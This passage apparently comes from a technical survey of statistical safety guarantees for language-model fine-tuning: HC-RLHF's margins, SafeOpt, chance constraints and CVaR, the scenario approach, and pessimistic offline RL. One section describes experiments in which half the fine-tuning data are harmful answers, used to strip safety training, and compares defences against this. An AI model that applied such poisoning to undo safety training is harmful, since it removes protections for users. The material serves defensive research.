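where $S$ is the standard deviation of the costs, $B$ is the number of responses in a training batch and $n_s$ is the number of test prompts. Without the factors 4 and 2, each term would be the margin of an ordinary *t* bound for a sample of that size. Chittepu and colleagues enlarge both because training compares a vast number of possible policies on the same data. They chose the two factors by experiment, as a good balance between safety and helpfulness.

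With their settings of $\delta=10\%$, 4,000 test prompts, and 128 responses per step across four graphics processors, the formula's first term is about 0.46 and the second 0.04, so the policy has to bring its average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. (If $B$ counts only the 32 responses on each processor, the margin is nearly a whole standard deviation.) The final test adds only 0.02 standard deviations. Over 90% of the training margin comes from the batch size, so doubling the held-out data would hardly change it, while a batch four times as large would roughly halve it. Two teams with the same $\delta$ and test data could therefore train under very different margins because one had the hardware for larger batches.

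Putting the spread into the constraint also changes which responses the policy learns to avoid. In the training signal, a response with cost $C$ incurs the penalty

$$\lambda\left[C+K(\delta)\,\frac{(C-m)^2}{2S}\right]$$

where $m$ is the average cost and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. (This leaves out a constant that doesn't affect training.) The squared term penalizes unusually harmful responses heavily, which is welcome if rare harms are the worry. But it also penalizes unusually safe ones. When $K(\delta)$ is 0.5, the total penalty starts to rise again once a response's cost is more than two standard deviations below average, and from that point the policy has an incentive not to become safer.

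After training, the team generates responses to the held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model and calculates the *t* bound. If the bound is at or below the limit, HC-RLHF returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found". The guarantee holds because an unsafe policy has a true average cost above the limit, so it can pass only if the bound is lower than that cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee does not depend on the hand-picked factors 4 and 2. They affect how often the policy passes, and a poor choice wastes time or reduces helpfulness.

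The same would hold for other rules of thumb during training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times, calculating the multiplier for each resample, and using one of the higher values to be cautious. They prove nothing about this rule, and their method has no final test to detect when it fails.

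The proof for HC-RLHF assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it depends on a reasonable but false assumption like this one, so HC-RLHF with the *t* bound fits their definition. With 4,000 prompts, the approximation is probably good unless the costs have a heavy tail. The proof also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the team tested, and Chittepu and colleagues leave changes in the mix to future work.

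### How strong the evidence for HC-RLHF is

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times, each time on 1,000 prompts resampled from their data, with a cost limit of 0 and $\delta=10\%$. None of the 30 policies exceeded the limit when their average costs were measured on a large separate dataset. With 0 failures in 30 trials, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the 10% allowed by the guarantee. A procedure that failed exactly 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of no failures in 30 trials. The resampled training sets also overlapped, so the trials were less independent than the bound requires.

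A bigger weakness is that all 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the result would have been the same without it. The trials show that training under the inflated constraint produced policies that met this limit, but not whether the test would catch a policy that didn't. A better experiment would weaken the training margin until a good share of the candidates were unsafe, then count how many of those the test approved.

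The comparison across five limits used 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. Only Safe RLHF missed any limits, those at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per limit can't establish a failure rate. Safe RLHF had no margin, so its two misses are unsurprising. HC-RLHF used a target well below each limit and landed below all five limits. Safe RLHF might have done the same with a hand-set margin, such as the $d=3$ in its original paper. Chittepu and colleagues did not test that, so the comparison supports having a margin but not this particular way of calculating it.

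They also report that HC-RLHF was more helpful as well as safer. When both 3-billion-parameter Llama policies gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher in 70% of cases. A stricter constraint cannot improve the best achievable balance of reward and drift penalty, so either HC-RLHF's policy had drifted further from the reference model or its training had gone better. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on 83 safety prompts, HC-RLHF won 23 comparisons, lost 14 and tied 46, a lead that could easily be due to chance. On 100 other prompts, it won 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness. These two results may not be independent, because in their later paper Chittepu and colleagues found that the same judge's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for dedicated reward and cost models. That paper compares Safe RLHF with several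 other methods and finds that Safe RLHF did best, but it does not include HC-RLHF.

The guarantee applies to the learned cost, so even perfect statistics would not correct the cost model's errors. Suppose the 18 harmful responses in 3,000 were those a cost model had flagged. The bound of 0.89% would then apply to the share of responses it flags. If the model misses 40% of harmful responses, the true harm rate could be as high as 1.5% without contradicting the bound. The remedy is to keep the cost model for training and have people label the responses in the final test, so that the exact bound applies to harm as people judge it.

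### Bounds that must hold throughout a search

A final test comes too late if merely trying an unsafe option does damage. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a physician looking for the best way to stimulate a patient's injured spinal cord, where a bad setting causes pain. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, searches for the setting that maximizes an unknown function while trying only settings whose value is above a safety threshold. The nearest equivalent in fine-tuning would be a team that tries each new version on real users.

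SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a smooth function from a few noisy measurements, gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ for each setting $x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the measured points. The algorithm forms the interval $\mu(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$. To check a new setting, it takes the lower end of the interval at a nearby safe setting and subtracts the most the function could fall over the distance between them. If the result is still above the threshold, it adds the new setting to the safe set. It then tries the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and updates the intervals.

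The algorithm relies on its intervals again in every round, so they have to be right for all settings and all rounds at once. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe if

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where $t$ is the round, $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about the function, and $B$ is an upper limit on the function's complexity (formally, on its squared norm in a certain space of functions). With $\delta=5\%$ and both $B$ and $\gamma_t$ equal to 1, the interval in round 10 extends 211 standard deviations each way. An algorithm with intervals that wide would hardly ever find a new setting it could call safe.

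Programmers have therefore used narrower intervals. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb and so lost the guarantee. The usual replacement is a constant such as 2, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025). An interval of two standard deviations covers about 95% of cases at a single point, but the proof needs the intervals to hold at every point in every round. Fiedler and colleagues propose a tighter formula that uses the measurements actually made and is practical to run while keeping the guarantee.

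Their formula still depends on the complexity limit, which nobody can determine directly for a real problem. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that a limit set too high makes the algorithm overcautious, while one set too low may let it try unsafe settings. In numerical experiments, limits that were too low led to significant safety violations, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that algorithms depending on such a limit cannot at present guarantee safety in practice. *PACSBO* therefore estimates the complexity from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves a safety guarantee for the result. Fiedler and colleagues instead drop the complexity limit from the safety argument and rely on a known maximum slope, which engineers can more often supply.

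HC-RLHF also uses hand-picked factors, but it then runs an independent test, whereas SafeOpt relies on its hand-picked width as the safety check. If a team has to expose users to intermediate versions of a model, it should run a separate test on held-out prompts before each release and divide $\delta$ among the releases, so that the chance of releasing any unsafe version stays below $\delta$.

### Putting the confidence into the constraint

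All these bounds take the measure of harm as given. A confidence level can also apply to the learned constraint itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, which uses records of experts' behaviour to infer the unstated rules they follow. For example, if human drivers never come within a certain distance of the car in front, the algorithm infers that this distance is a limit. With few demonstrations, the inferred rule may be too loose.

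In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) aim to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with a chosen confidence. A neural network takes a sequence of actions and estimates what share of people would judge it safe. Its output is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible shares from 0 to 1. The method uses a low quantile of this distribution, such as the 10% quantile for 90% confidence, whereas earlier methods used the mean. With parameters 9 and 1, which might result from a handful of supporting examples, the mean is 0.90 and the 10% quantile is 0.77. With parameters 99 and 1, they are 0.99 and 0.98. The margin between them shrinks as evidence accumulates, much as it does in the exact binomial bound, which is itself a quantile of a Beta distribution.

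The method can also show whether there are enough demonstrations. With too few, the constraint is very strict and the policy earns little reward, so the team collects more demonstrations until the policy earns the required reward at the chosen confidence. In a simulated walking task at 80% confidence, the policy earned more reward with 200 demonstrations than with 100, and still more with 300. In all three cases, the share of runs that broke the true constraint eventually fell below 20%. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

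At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% in four of five simulated robot tasks, and the fifth was hard for every method. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues treat this as a sign that the confidence level is accurate, but the two percentages measure different things. A constraint that is slightly too loose could lead to violations in every run or in almost none, depending on how often the policy does what the constraint wrongly allows. The confidence level also comes from a neural network's estimate of its uncertainty, which can be wrong, and the method assumes that the demonstrators behaved optimally and obeyed the constraint.

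For a language model, the corresponding step would be to train the cost model to give a cautious estimate of harm where labels are scarce. This addresses the part of model error that comes from limited data, which a bound on the average learned cost doesn't account for. The training constraint would be stricter in those cases, but the team would still need the final test on human labels to find out whether it was strict enough.

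## Limiting how often harm occurs: chance constraints

Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF limit the average cost of a policy's responses, but a low average does not mean that harm is rare. Suppose three policies have the costs below, where a cost above 0 marks a harmful response.

| Policy | Costs | Average cost | Share above 0 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% at −5, 10% at 15 | −3.0 | 10% | 15 |
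| B | 96% at −5, 4% at 1 | −4.8 | 4% | −0.2 |
| C | 96% at −5, 4% at 40 | −3.2 | 4% | 31 |

All three policies meet the target of −3 that Safe RLHF used in its later rounds, which already includes a margin. Policy A meets it even though one in ten of its responses is badly harmful, because the low costs of the other nine offset the high cost of that one.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) works out how often a quantity that is never negative can exceed a threshold while its average stays within a limit. If the average may be as high as $\mu$, any share of cases smaller than $\mu/\tau$ can exceed a threshold $\tau$. An average limit of 0.1 therefore lets almost 20% of cases exceed 0.5. This bound doesn't apply to scores from a cost model, because they have no lower limit. If half of the responses score 20 and the other half score −30, the average is still only −5.

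### Limits on frequency, on the tail and on the whole distribution

A *chance constraint* limits the frequency of harm directly:

$$P(\text{cost}>\text{limit})\;\le\;\alpha$$

A rule that at most 1% of responses may be harmful is a chance constraint with a tolerance of 1%. At a tolerance of 5%, policies B and C in the table satisfy the constraint, but policy A does not. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti credit the approach to Charnes and Cooper, whose paper on it appeared in 1959.

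A chance constraint ignores severity, so it treats B and C alike although C's harmful responses are far worse. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the costs of the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. Only policy B keeps this average below 0. Any policy that does so also meets the chance constraint, because if more than 5% of its costs were above 0, the average of the worst 5% would be above 0.

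With a learned cost, it is often safer to limit how often harm occurs than to limit CVaR. A chance constraint only requires the learned cost to place each response on the correct side of the limit. CVaR also accounts for severity, but it depends on the size of the most extreme scores, which comparisons between responses hardly determine. A chance constraint can account for severity by setting a lower tolerance for the most serious categories of harm.

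*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's whole cost distribution with the reference model's. Its method, RAD, starts from *first-order stochastic dominance*, which here means that the policy's cost exceeds any given threshold no more often than the reference model's does. This is a chance constraint at every threshold. Equivalently, every quantile of the policy's costs, $Q_\pi(q)$, must be no higher than the same quantile of the reference model's, $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$.

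Few pairs of policies can be ranked this way, so RAD trains under a looser constraint:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The weights $w(q)$ set how much each quantile matters, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement required. Quantiles that get worse count as zero instead of reducing the total. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, a policy could meet the requirement by lowering the first 95% of its quantiles by 11, for a total of 10.45, even if the worst 5% rose by any amount. Chittepu and colleagues therefore guarantee that the weighted risk will fall by at least $\kappa$ only when no quantile gets worse. They report that any worsening typically fades as training converges.

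The RAD experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained three times with each of seven weightings, and compared the results with Safe RLHF under a cost limit of −10. The cost model rated 55% of the starting model's responses safe, and 93% of responses after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with all the weight on the worst 10% of costs, and 94% to 96% with weights that rise gradually towards the worst cases. It reached only 92% with equal weights and 88% with all the weight on the 90% quantile, and both figures varied widely between runs. The gain over Safe RLHF therefore seems to come from emphasizing the tail, since comparing whole distributions with equal weights produced no improvement.

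The version that scored 97% had a higher average cost and lower rewards than Safe RLHF, as expected when training concentrates on the tail. As in the HC-RLHF experiments, the same cost model was used for training and evaluation, and its zero point was not set using safe-or-harmful labels. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated this version more harmless than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and less harmless in 24.9%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Two of the versions with gradually rising weights had larger leads over Safe RLHF, at about 30% to 21% and 28% to 20%.

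### The multiple of the standard deviation

If a team knows only the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of the costs, it can turn a chance constraint into a limit on the average:

$$m+k\,s\;\le\;\text{limit}$$

The multiple $k$ depends on the tolerance $\alpha$ and on the distribution the team assumes for the costs. If the costs follow a normal distribution, $k$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. It is 1.645 for a tolerance of 5% and 2.33 for 1%.

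*Cantelli's inequality* gives a multiple that holds for every shape. For any positive $t$ and $u$, a cost that exceeds the mean by $t$ or more makes $(C-m+u)^2$ at least $(t+u)^2$. The share of such costs is therefore at most

$$\frac{E\big[(C-m+u)^2\big]}{(t+u)^2}=\frac{s^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u=s^2/t$, where it equals $s^2/(s^2+t^2)$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives

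$$k=\frac{t}{s}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

The required multiple of the standard deviation is 4.36 for a tolerance of 5% and 9.95 for 1%. No smaller multiple would work for every distribution. For example, if 5% of costs lie 4.36 standard deviations above the mean and the other 95% lie 0.23 below it, the inequality holds with equality.

With a standard deviation of 4, a limit of 0 and a tolerance of 1%, the average cost must be at most −9.3 if the costs are normally distributed, and at most −39.8 if the shape of their distribution is unknown. This gap grows as the tolerance shrinks, because it is hard to judge how likely rare events are from the mean and standard deviation alone. If the team had clipped its scores at −20, no policy could reach an average of −39.8.

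The multiple $k$ covers the spread of individual responses, so collecting more data doesn't change it. The margin in HC-RLHF's final test, which was 0.02 standard deviations for 4,000 prompts, shrinks as the sample grows because it covers the error in an estimated average. A team with thousands of labelled responses doesn't need $k$, though, because it can apply the exact binomial bound to the number of harmful ones.

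### Replacing the count with a function that training can use

Counting violations works for evaluating a finished model but not for training one. Each response adds 1 to the count if its cost is above the limit and 0 otherwise, so a small change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. The gradient, which would indicate how to reduce violations, is therefore zero almost everywhere.

The usual remedy is to replace the 0-or-1 step with a function that never lies below it. If $z$ is the cost minus the limit, the *ramp* $\max(1+z/t,\,0)$ is 0 until $z$ reaches $-t$ and then rises linearly, passing through 1 at $z=0$. The ramp's average is never lower than the share of violations, so keeping that average at or below $\alpha$ guarantees that the chance constraint holds on the same data.

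*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) shows that the ramp is the tightest choice among *convex* functions, meaning those that never curve downwards. A convex function that equals 1 at zero never falls below its tangent there, so if it is also never negative, it never falls below a ramp. The paper lets the optimizer choose the width $t$ too, and proves that with the best $t$ the constraint is equivalent to requiring CVaR to be at or below the limit, which makes a limit on the tail average the tightest convex substitute for a limit on frequency.

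An exponential function is smoother but stricter. It leads to a measure called entropic value at risk, which *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) places above CVaR for any distribution. For normally distributed costs, the extra strictness is easy to calculate:

| Requirement | Multiple at 5% tolerance | Multiple at 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, normal costs | 1.645 | 2.33 |
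| Ramp with the best width (CVaR), normal costs | 2.06 | 2.67 |
| Exponential with the best scale, normal costs | 2.45 | 3.03 |
| Chance constraint, any distribution (Cantelli) | 4.36 | 9.95 |

The ramp guarantees the chance constraint only for the distribution the average is taken over. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)*, a 2019 review, warns that a CVaR constraint estimated from samples may not be safe. A finite sample can easily miss the rare costs that CVaR depends on.

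### Enforcing the limit on a sample

One way to allow for the finite sample is to set a stricter tolerance on the sample than the true limit. Luedtke and Ahmed proved in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (2007) that, given enough samples, a solution that meets the stricter tolerance also meets the true limit with high probability, and they calculated how many samples are needed.

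The exact binomial bound shows roughly how much stricter the in-sample tolerance must be. In the test with 3,000 prompts and a 1% limit, a single model chosen in advance can give at most 20 harmful responses, or 0.67%, and still pass. If the optimizer can return any of 1,000 candidates, the Bonferroni correction lowers that maximum to 10, or 0.33%. The margin grows with the number of models the optimizer could have chosen, which is enormous for a neural network.

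The *scenario approach*, which Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, developed for engineering design, goes further and allows no violations in the sample. The designer draws $N$ random cases and finds the best solution that satisfies the requirement in all of them. For a problem with $m$ adjustable variables, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient number of cases:

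$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+m\right)$$

The number of variables matters because in a convex problem at most $m$ of the sampled cases determine the solution. Removing any other case would leave the solution unchanged, so the remaining cases act much like a held-out test with no failures. With a single variable, the sharper bound by Campi and Garatti reduces to $(1-\alpha)^N\le\delta$, which is the same calculation as for a test that finds no harm.

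For 10 variables, a tolerance of 5% and a failure probability of 0.001%, the formula gives 861 cases, and the sharper bound reduces this to 581. For a million variables, the formula gives about 40 million. Entesari and Fazlyab trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to a frozen network, but these contain about 19 million variables in their 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The formula would require about 750 million safety examples for that many variables, and they had 5,000.

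A larger dataset would not restore the guarantee, because the formula assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to decisions of any kind, but nearly every training example shifts a network's weights a little, so few examples are left to act as a test. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011) lets the designer discard some of the sampled cases, which improves the solution but weakens the assurance of safety. A held-out test avoids the difficulty with neural networks, because the number of prompts it needs does not depend on the network's size.

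### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The aim is to teach it a new task without undoing its safety training. They use no cost model. Each entry in their safety dataset pairs a prompt $x_i$ with a safe response $y_i$, and they measure how much less probable that response has become under the model being trained, $\pi$, than under the reference model:

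$$\Delta_i=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A degradation $\Delta_i$ of 0.1 means that the safe response has lost about 10% of its original probability. The chance constraint requires that at most a share $\alpha$ of the safety examples degrade by more than $\tau$. For training, they replace the count with a ramp:

$$g=\text{average of }\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)-\alpha\;\le\;0$$

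Here $\beta$ is the slope of the ramp, not the strength of the drift penalty.

At every step, the algorithm computes the gradient $\nabla L$ of the fine-tuning loss and the gradient $\nabla g$ of the constraint. Ordinary training would move the weights in the direction $-\nabla L$. The algorithm instead takes the closest direction $v$ that satisfies

$$\nabla g\cdot v\;\le\;-\kappa\,g$$

If $-\nabla L$ already does, the algorithm leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that works:

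$$v=-\nabla L-\lambda\nabla g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

Entesari and Fazlyab set $\kappa$ to the inverse of the learning rate, or step size. To a first approximation, a single step may then go all the way to the limit, and if the model already exceeds the limit, the step must bring it back. The method recalculates the weight $\lambda$ at each step, so nobody has to tune a penalty, but this requires a second gradient, which doubles the time per step. The experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the components of each step, which makes the approximation less accurate.

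The calculation assumes exact values of $g$ and $\nabla g$, but the algorithm estimates them from a *minibatch* of 10 safety examples. A 5% tolerance amounts to half a violation per batch. If 5% of all examples broke the threshold, about 60% of batches would contain no violations, and the rest would have a violation rate of at least 10%.

To allow for this noise, Entesari and Fazlyab propose adding a safety margin $\rho$ and enforcing $g+\rho\le0$, which has the same effect as lowering the tolerance from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\rho$. They report no value for $\rho$, so their experiments don't help in choosing one.

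### What the main setting requires

The main experiments used $\tau=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$. With these numbers the threshold cancels out of the ramp:

$$\max\big(1+10(\Delta_i-0.1),\,0\big)=\max(10\Delta_i,\,0)$$

Requiring the average of this to be at most 0.05 is the same as requiring

$$\text{average of }\max(\Delta_i,0)\;\le\;0.005$$

The original chance constraint would let 95% of the safe responses lose up to 10% of their probability and the other 5% lose any amount. A loss of 0.6% on every response violates the version used in training, even though each loss is far below the 10% threshold.

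In this setting, the method still limits an average. This is better than limiting an ordinary average because gains on some examples cannot offset losses on others. But it gives every degraded example the same weight, however large the degradation.

This helps to explain why the tolerance had so little effect. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 on one task, the share of harmful responses stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% and followed no trend. That 2-point range is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.2 points across repeated runs with identical settings in the main experiment on the same task. A team that set $\alpha=0.05$ believing that this allowed 5% of cases to fail would be misunderstanding the constraint.

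The slope also matters. With $\beta=1$, every example contributes 0.9 before fine-tuning, far above the tolerance of 0.05, so the constraint requires the geometric mean probability of safe responses to more than double. Anyone adapting the method should first evaluate the ramp on the unchanged reference model to see whether the constraint preserves the model's behaviour or requires an improvement.

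### Results with half the training data poisoned

To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open models on 5,000 safe responses. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful answers to harmful requests. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). A classifier then judged each model's responses to 700 harmful prompts that were not in the training data. The results for fine-tuned models are averages over three runs, and "before" refers to the model after safety training and before fine-tuning.

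| Model and task | Harmful: before | Harmful: plain fine-tuning | Harmful: with constraint | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: plain fine-tuning | Accuracy: with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, SST-2 | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 94.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 4B, AG News | 35.0% | 54.5% | 34.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 4B, GSM8K | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
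| Qwen 9B, SST-2 | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 9B, AG News | 54.6% | 67.2% | 53.6% | 85.5% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 9B, GSM8K | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 8B, SST-2 | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 83.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 8B, AG News | 78.6% | 91.5% | 78.5% | 85.0% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

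Plain fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by 11 to 29 percentage points. With the constraint, the share stayed within about one point of its starting value in all nine cases. On the two classification tasks, the constraint lowered accuracy by at most about five points.

However, the constraint only limits degradation relative to the reference model, and the "safe" Llama model already gave harmful responses to 79% of the harmful prompts, up from 55% before its safety training. The same training also made the larger Qwen model more harmful. A relative limit therefore needs to be combined with an absolute one.

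On GSM8K, safety and accuracy conflict. Plain fine-tuning raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 28% to 63%, while constrained fine-tuning lowered it slightly, to 27%. Two other defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT, kept harm equally low but reached only about 14% accuracy. With a third, SafeGrad, the model reached 54% but gave harmful responses to almost half of the prompts.

The best choice depends on how much of its data a team expects to be poisoned. With 5% of the examples poisoned instead of 50%, SafeGrad reached 62% accuracy with 41.5% harmful responses, while the constrained model reached 39.5% accuracy with 38.6% harmful responses. Many teams would accept about three more points of harm on adversarial prompts for about 23 more points of accuracy, but a team with a firm harm limit between 38.6% and 41.5% could not.

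It is unclear how much of the lost accuracy is unavoidable. The ramp is much stricter than the chance constraint it replaces, so with a looser ramp the model might have learned more mathematics at the same level of harm. Entesari and Fazlyab varied the settings only on SST-2, where accuracy is above 90% at every setting, so their results don't show whether a looser ramp would have helped.

### A constraint on fixed responses

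The constraint applies only to 5,000 responses written in advance, not to the model's own responses. A harmful answer to a prompt can become more probable at the expense of safe answers that are not in the dataset. The probability of the answer in the dataset then stays the same, so the constraint's value does not change.

An experiment with a safer starting model suggests that this gap matters. Entesari and Fazlyab applied their constraint to a version of the smaller Qwen model that had been trained with another defence, Antibody, and gave harmful responses to only 20.4% of the test prompts. After constrained fine-tuning on SST-2, it gave harmful responses to 37.8%, compared with 34.0% for the model that started out less safe. They conclude that the probabilities of the listed responses do not fully capture the added safety. They did not retune the settings for this model, so a smaller $\tau$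 might have preserved more of that safety.

They suggest that future work apply the chance constraint to a learned score of the model's own responses. With a cost model, that would mean requiring the average of $\max(1+\beta C,\,0)$ to be at most $\alpha$, where $C$ is the cost of a freshly generated response. The constraint would follow the model's behaviour as it changes, but it would also be exposed to the selection effect.

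## Being more cautious where data are thin: pessimistic offline reinforcement learning

The selection effect is usually strongest where the cost model was trained on few labels, but HC-RLHF and chance-constrained fine-tuning use one margin for the whole policy. Pessimistic methods give each response its own margin, which is wider where labels are scarcer.

These methods come from *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed dataset. When an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a worse result than predicted and corrects its estimate. An offline algorithm can't try the action, so the error remains. RLHF is partly offline because, although the policy generates new responses throughout training, the human labels behind the reward and cost models usually date from before training began. A dataset's *coverage* of a policy is how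 well it represents the responses the policy would give.

### Why one constant margin fails

Suppose a team is choosing between two styles of answer to questions about medication, and the limit on average cost is 0. Individual costs have a standard deviation of 1, so a one-sided 95% bound adds $1.645/\sqrt n$ to the average cost of $n$ examples.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 400 | 4 |
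| Estimated cost | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Margin | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Upper bound | −0.42 | +0.02 |

The team uses style A because B's upper bound is above the limit, even though B looks safer. No constant margin would lead to the same choice. With a margin of 0.08, both styles would pass, and the team would pick B for its lower estimate. A margin of 0.82 would reject both, although 400 examples are good evidence that A is safe.

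Despite the rejection, if the team knew nothing about either style beforehand, there would be a 72% chance that B is safer than A. There would also be a 5.5% chance that B's true cost is above 0, which is slightly more than the team accepts. If B's average stayed at −0.8, labeling another 15 examples of it would bring its upper bound below A's.

Thin data are more dangerous when there are many options. Suppose there are 100 styles like B, each with four examples and a true cost of 0.1, which is over the limit. The lowest of their estimates would be about −1.15 on average, so a team that picked the lowest estimate would almost always pick a harmful style over A. This is the selection effect again, concentrated on the options with the least data, and Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call it *spurious correlation* in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* A margin of 1.645 standard errors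 is too small here, since about three of the 100 harmful styles would pass. The Bonferroni correction for 100 options raises the margin to 3.3 standard errors, and A still passes easily.

### The rule and its guarantee

Let $\hat R$ and $\hat C$ be the estimated reward and cost of a response, and let $u_R$ and $u_C$ measure how far each estimate could plausibly be off. The pessimistic version of the Safe RLHF problem is

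$$\text{maximize the average of }\hat R(x,y)-u_R(x,y)\text{, minus the drift penalty,}$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad\text{average of }\hat C(x,y)+u_C(x,y)\;\le\;\text{limit}$$

The safety margin is now the average of $u_C$ over the policy's own responses. A policy can reduce it by giving responses that resemble the labelled ones. If the bounds hold for all responses at once with probability $1-\delta$, then with that probability every policy that satisfies the constraint truly meets the limit, however the optimizer found it.

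Counting examples works for two styles of answer but not for full responses, since nearly every response is unique. A linear model lets similar responses share information. It describes each response by $d$ numbers, the *features* $\phi(x,y)$, which could be the values in the last hidden layer of a network, and assumes that the true reward or cost is a weighted sum of them. Jin and colleagues then use

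$$u(x,y)=k\sqrt{\phi(x,y)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(x,y)},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top+I$$

where the sum runs over the examples in the dataset and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\Lambda$ records how strongly the data represent each combination of features, and $u$ is large for combinations they hardly contain. If each style of answer has one feature to itself, the formula reduces to $k/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is almost the margin in the example.

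Jin and colleagues analyse reward only. For a task with a single step, such as giving one response, their guarantee is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{best policy's reward}-\text{learned policy's reward}\;\le\;2\times\text{average of }u\text{ under the best policy}$$

The proof is short when there is only one prompt. The chosen response's true reward is at least its lower bound. That lower bound is at least as high as the best response's, because the algorithm picks the response with the highest lower bound. The best response's lower bound is at most $2u$ below its true reward, so the chosen response's true reward is at most $2u$ below the best response's. This result doesn't depend on the margins of any other responses, so it doesn't matter how badly the data cover them. The same argument works for costs with the signs reversed.

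Much of the earlier theory assumed that the dataset covered every action reasonably well. Jin and colleagues drop that assumption, but their bound on the gap between the learned policy and the best policy is small only if the data cover what the best policy would do. In that case the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of examples. If the data include only four examples of the best response, the bound allows a large gap.

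The guarantee also requires the linear model to be right and $k$ to be large enough. For a single-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem sets $k$ to an unspecified constant times $d\sqrt{\ln(2dK/\delta)}$. With 768 features, 74,000 examples and $\delta=5\%$, $k$ is about 3,600 times the constant. Even a response identical to all 74,000 examples would have a margin of 13 times the constant. Jin and colleagues mention that splitting the sample reduces the dependence on $d$, but anyone who applies the formula to a language model will probably have to choose $k$ by experiment and give up the guarantee.

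### From examples to comparisons

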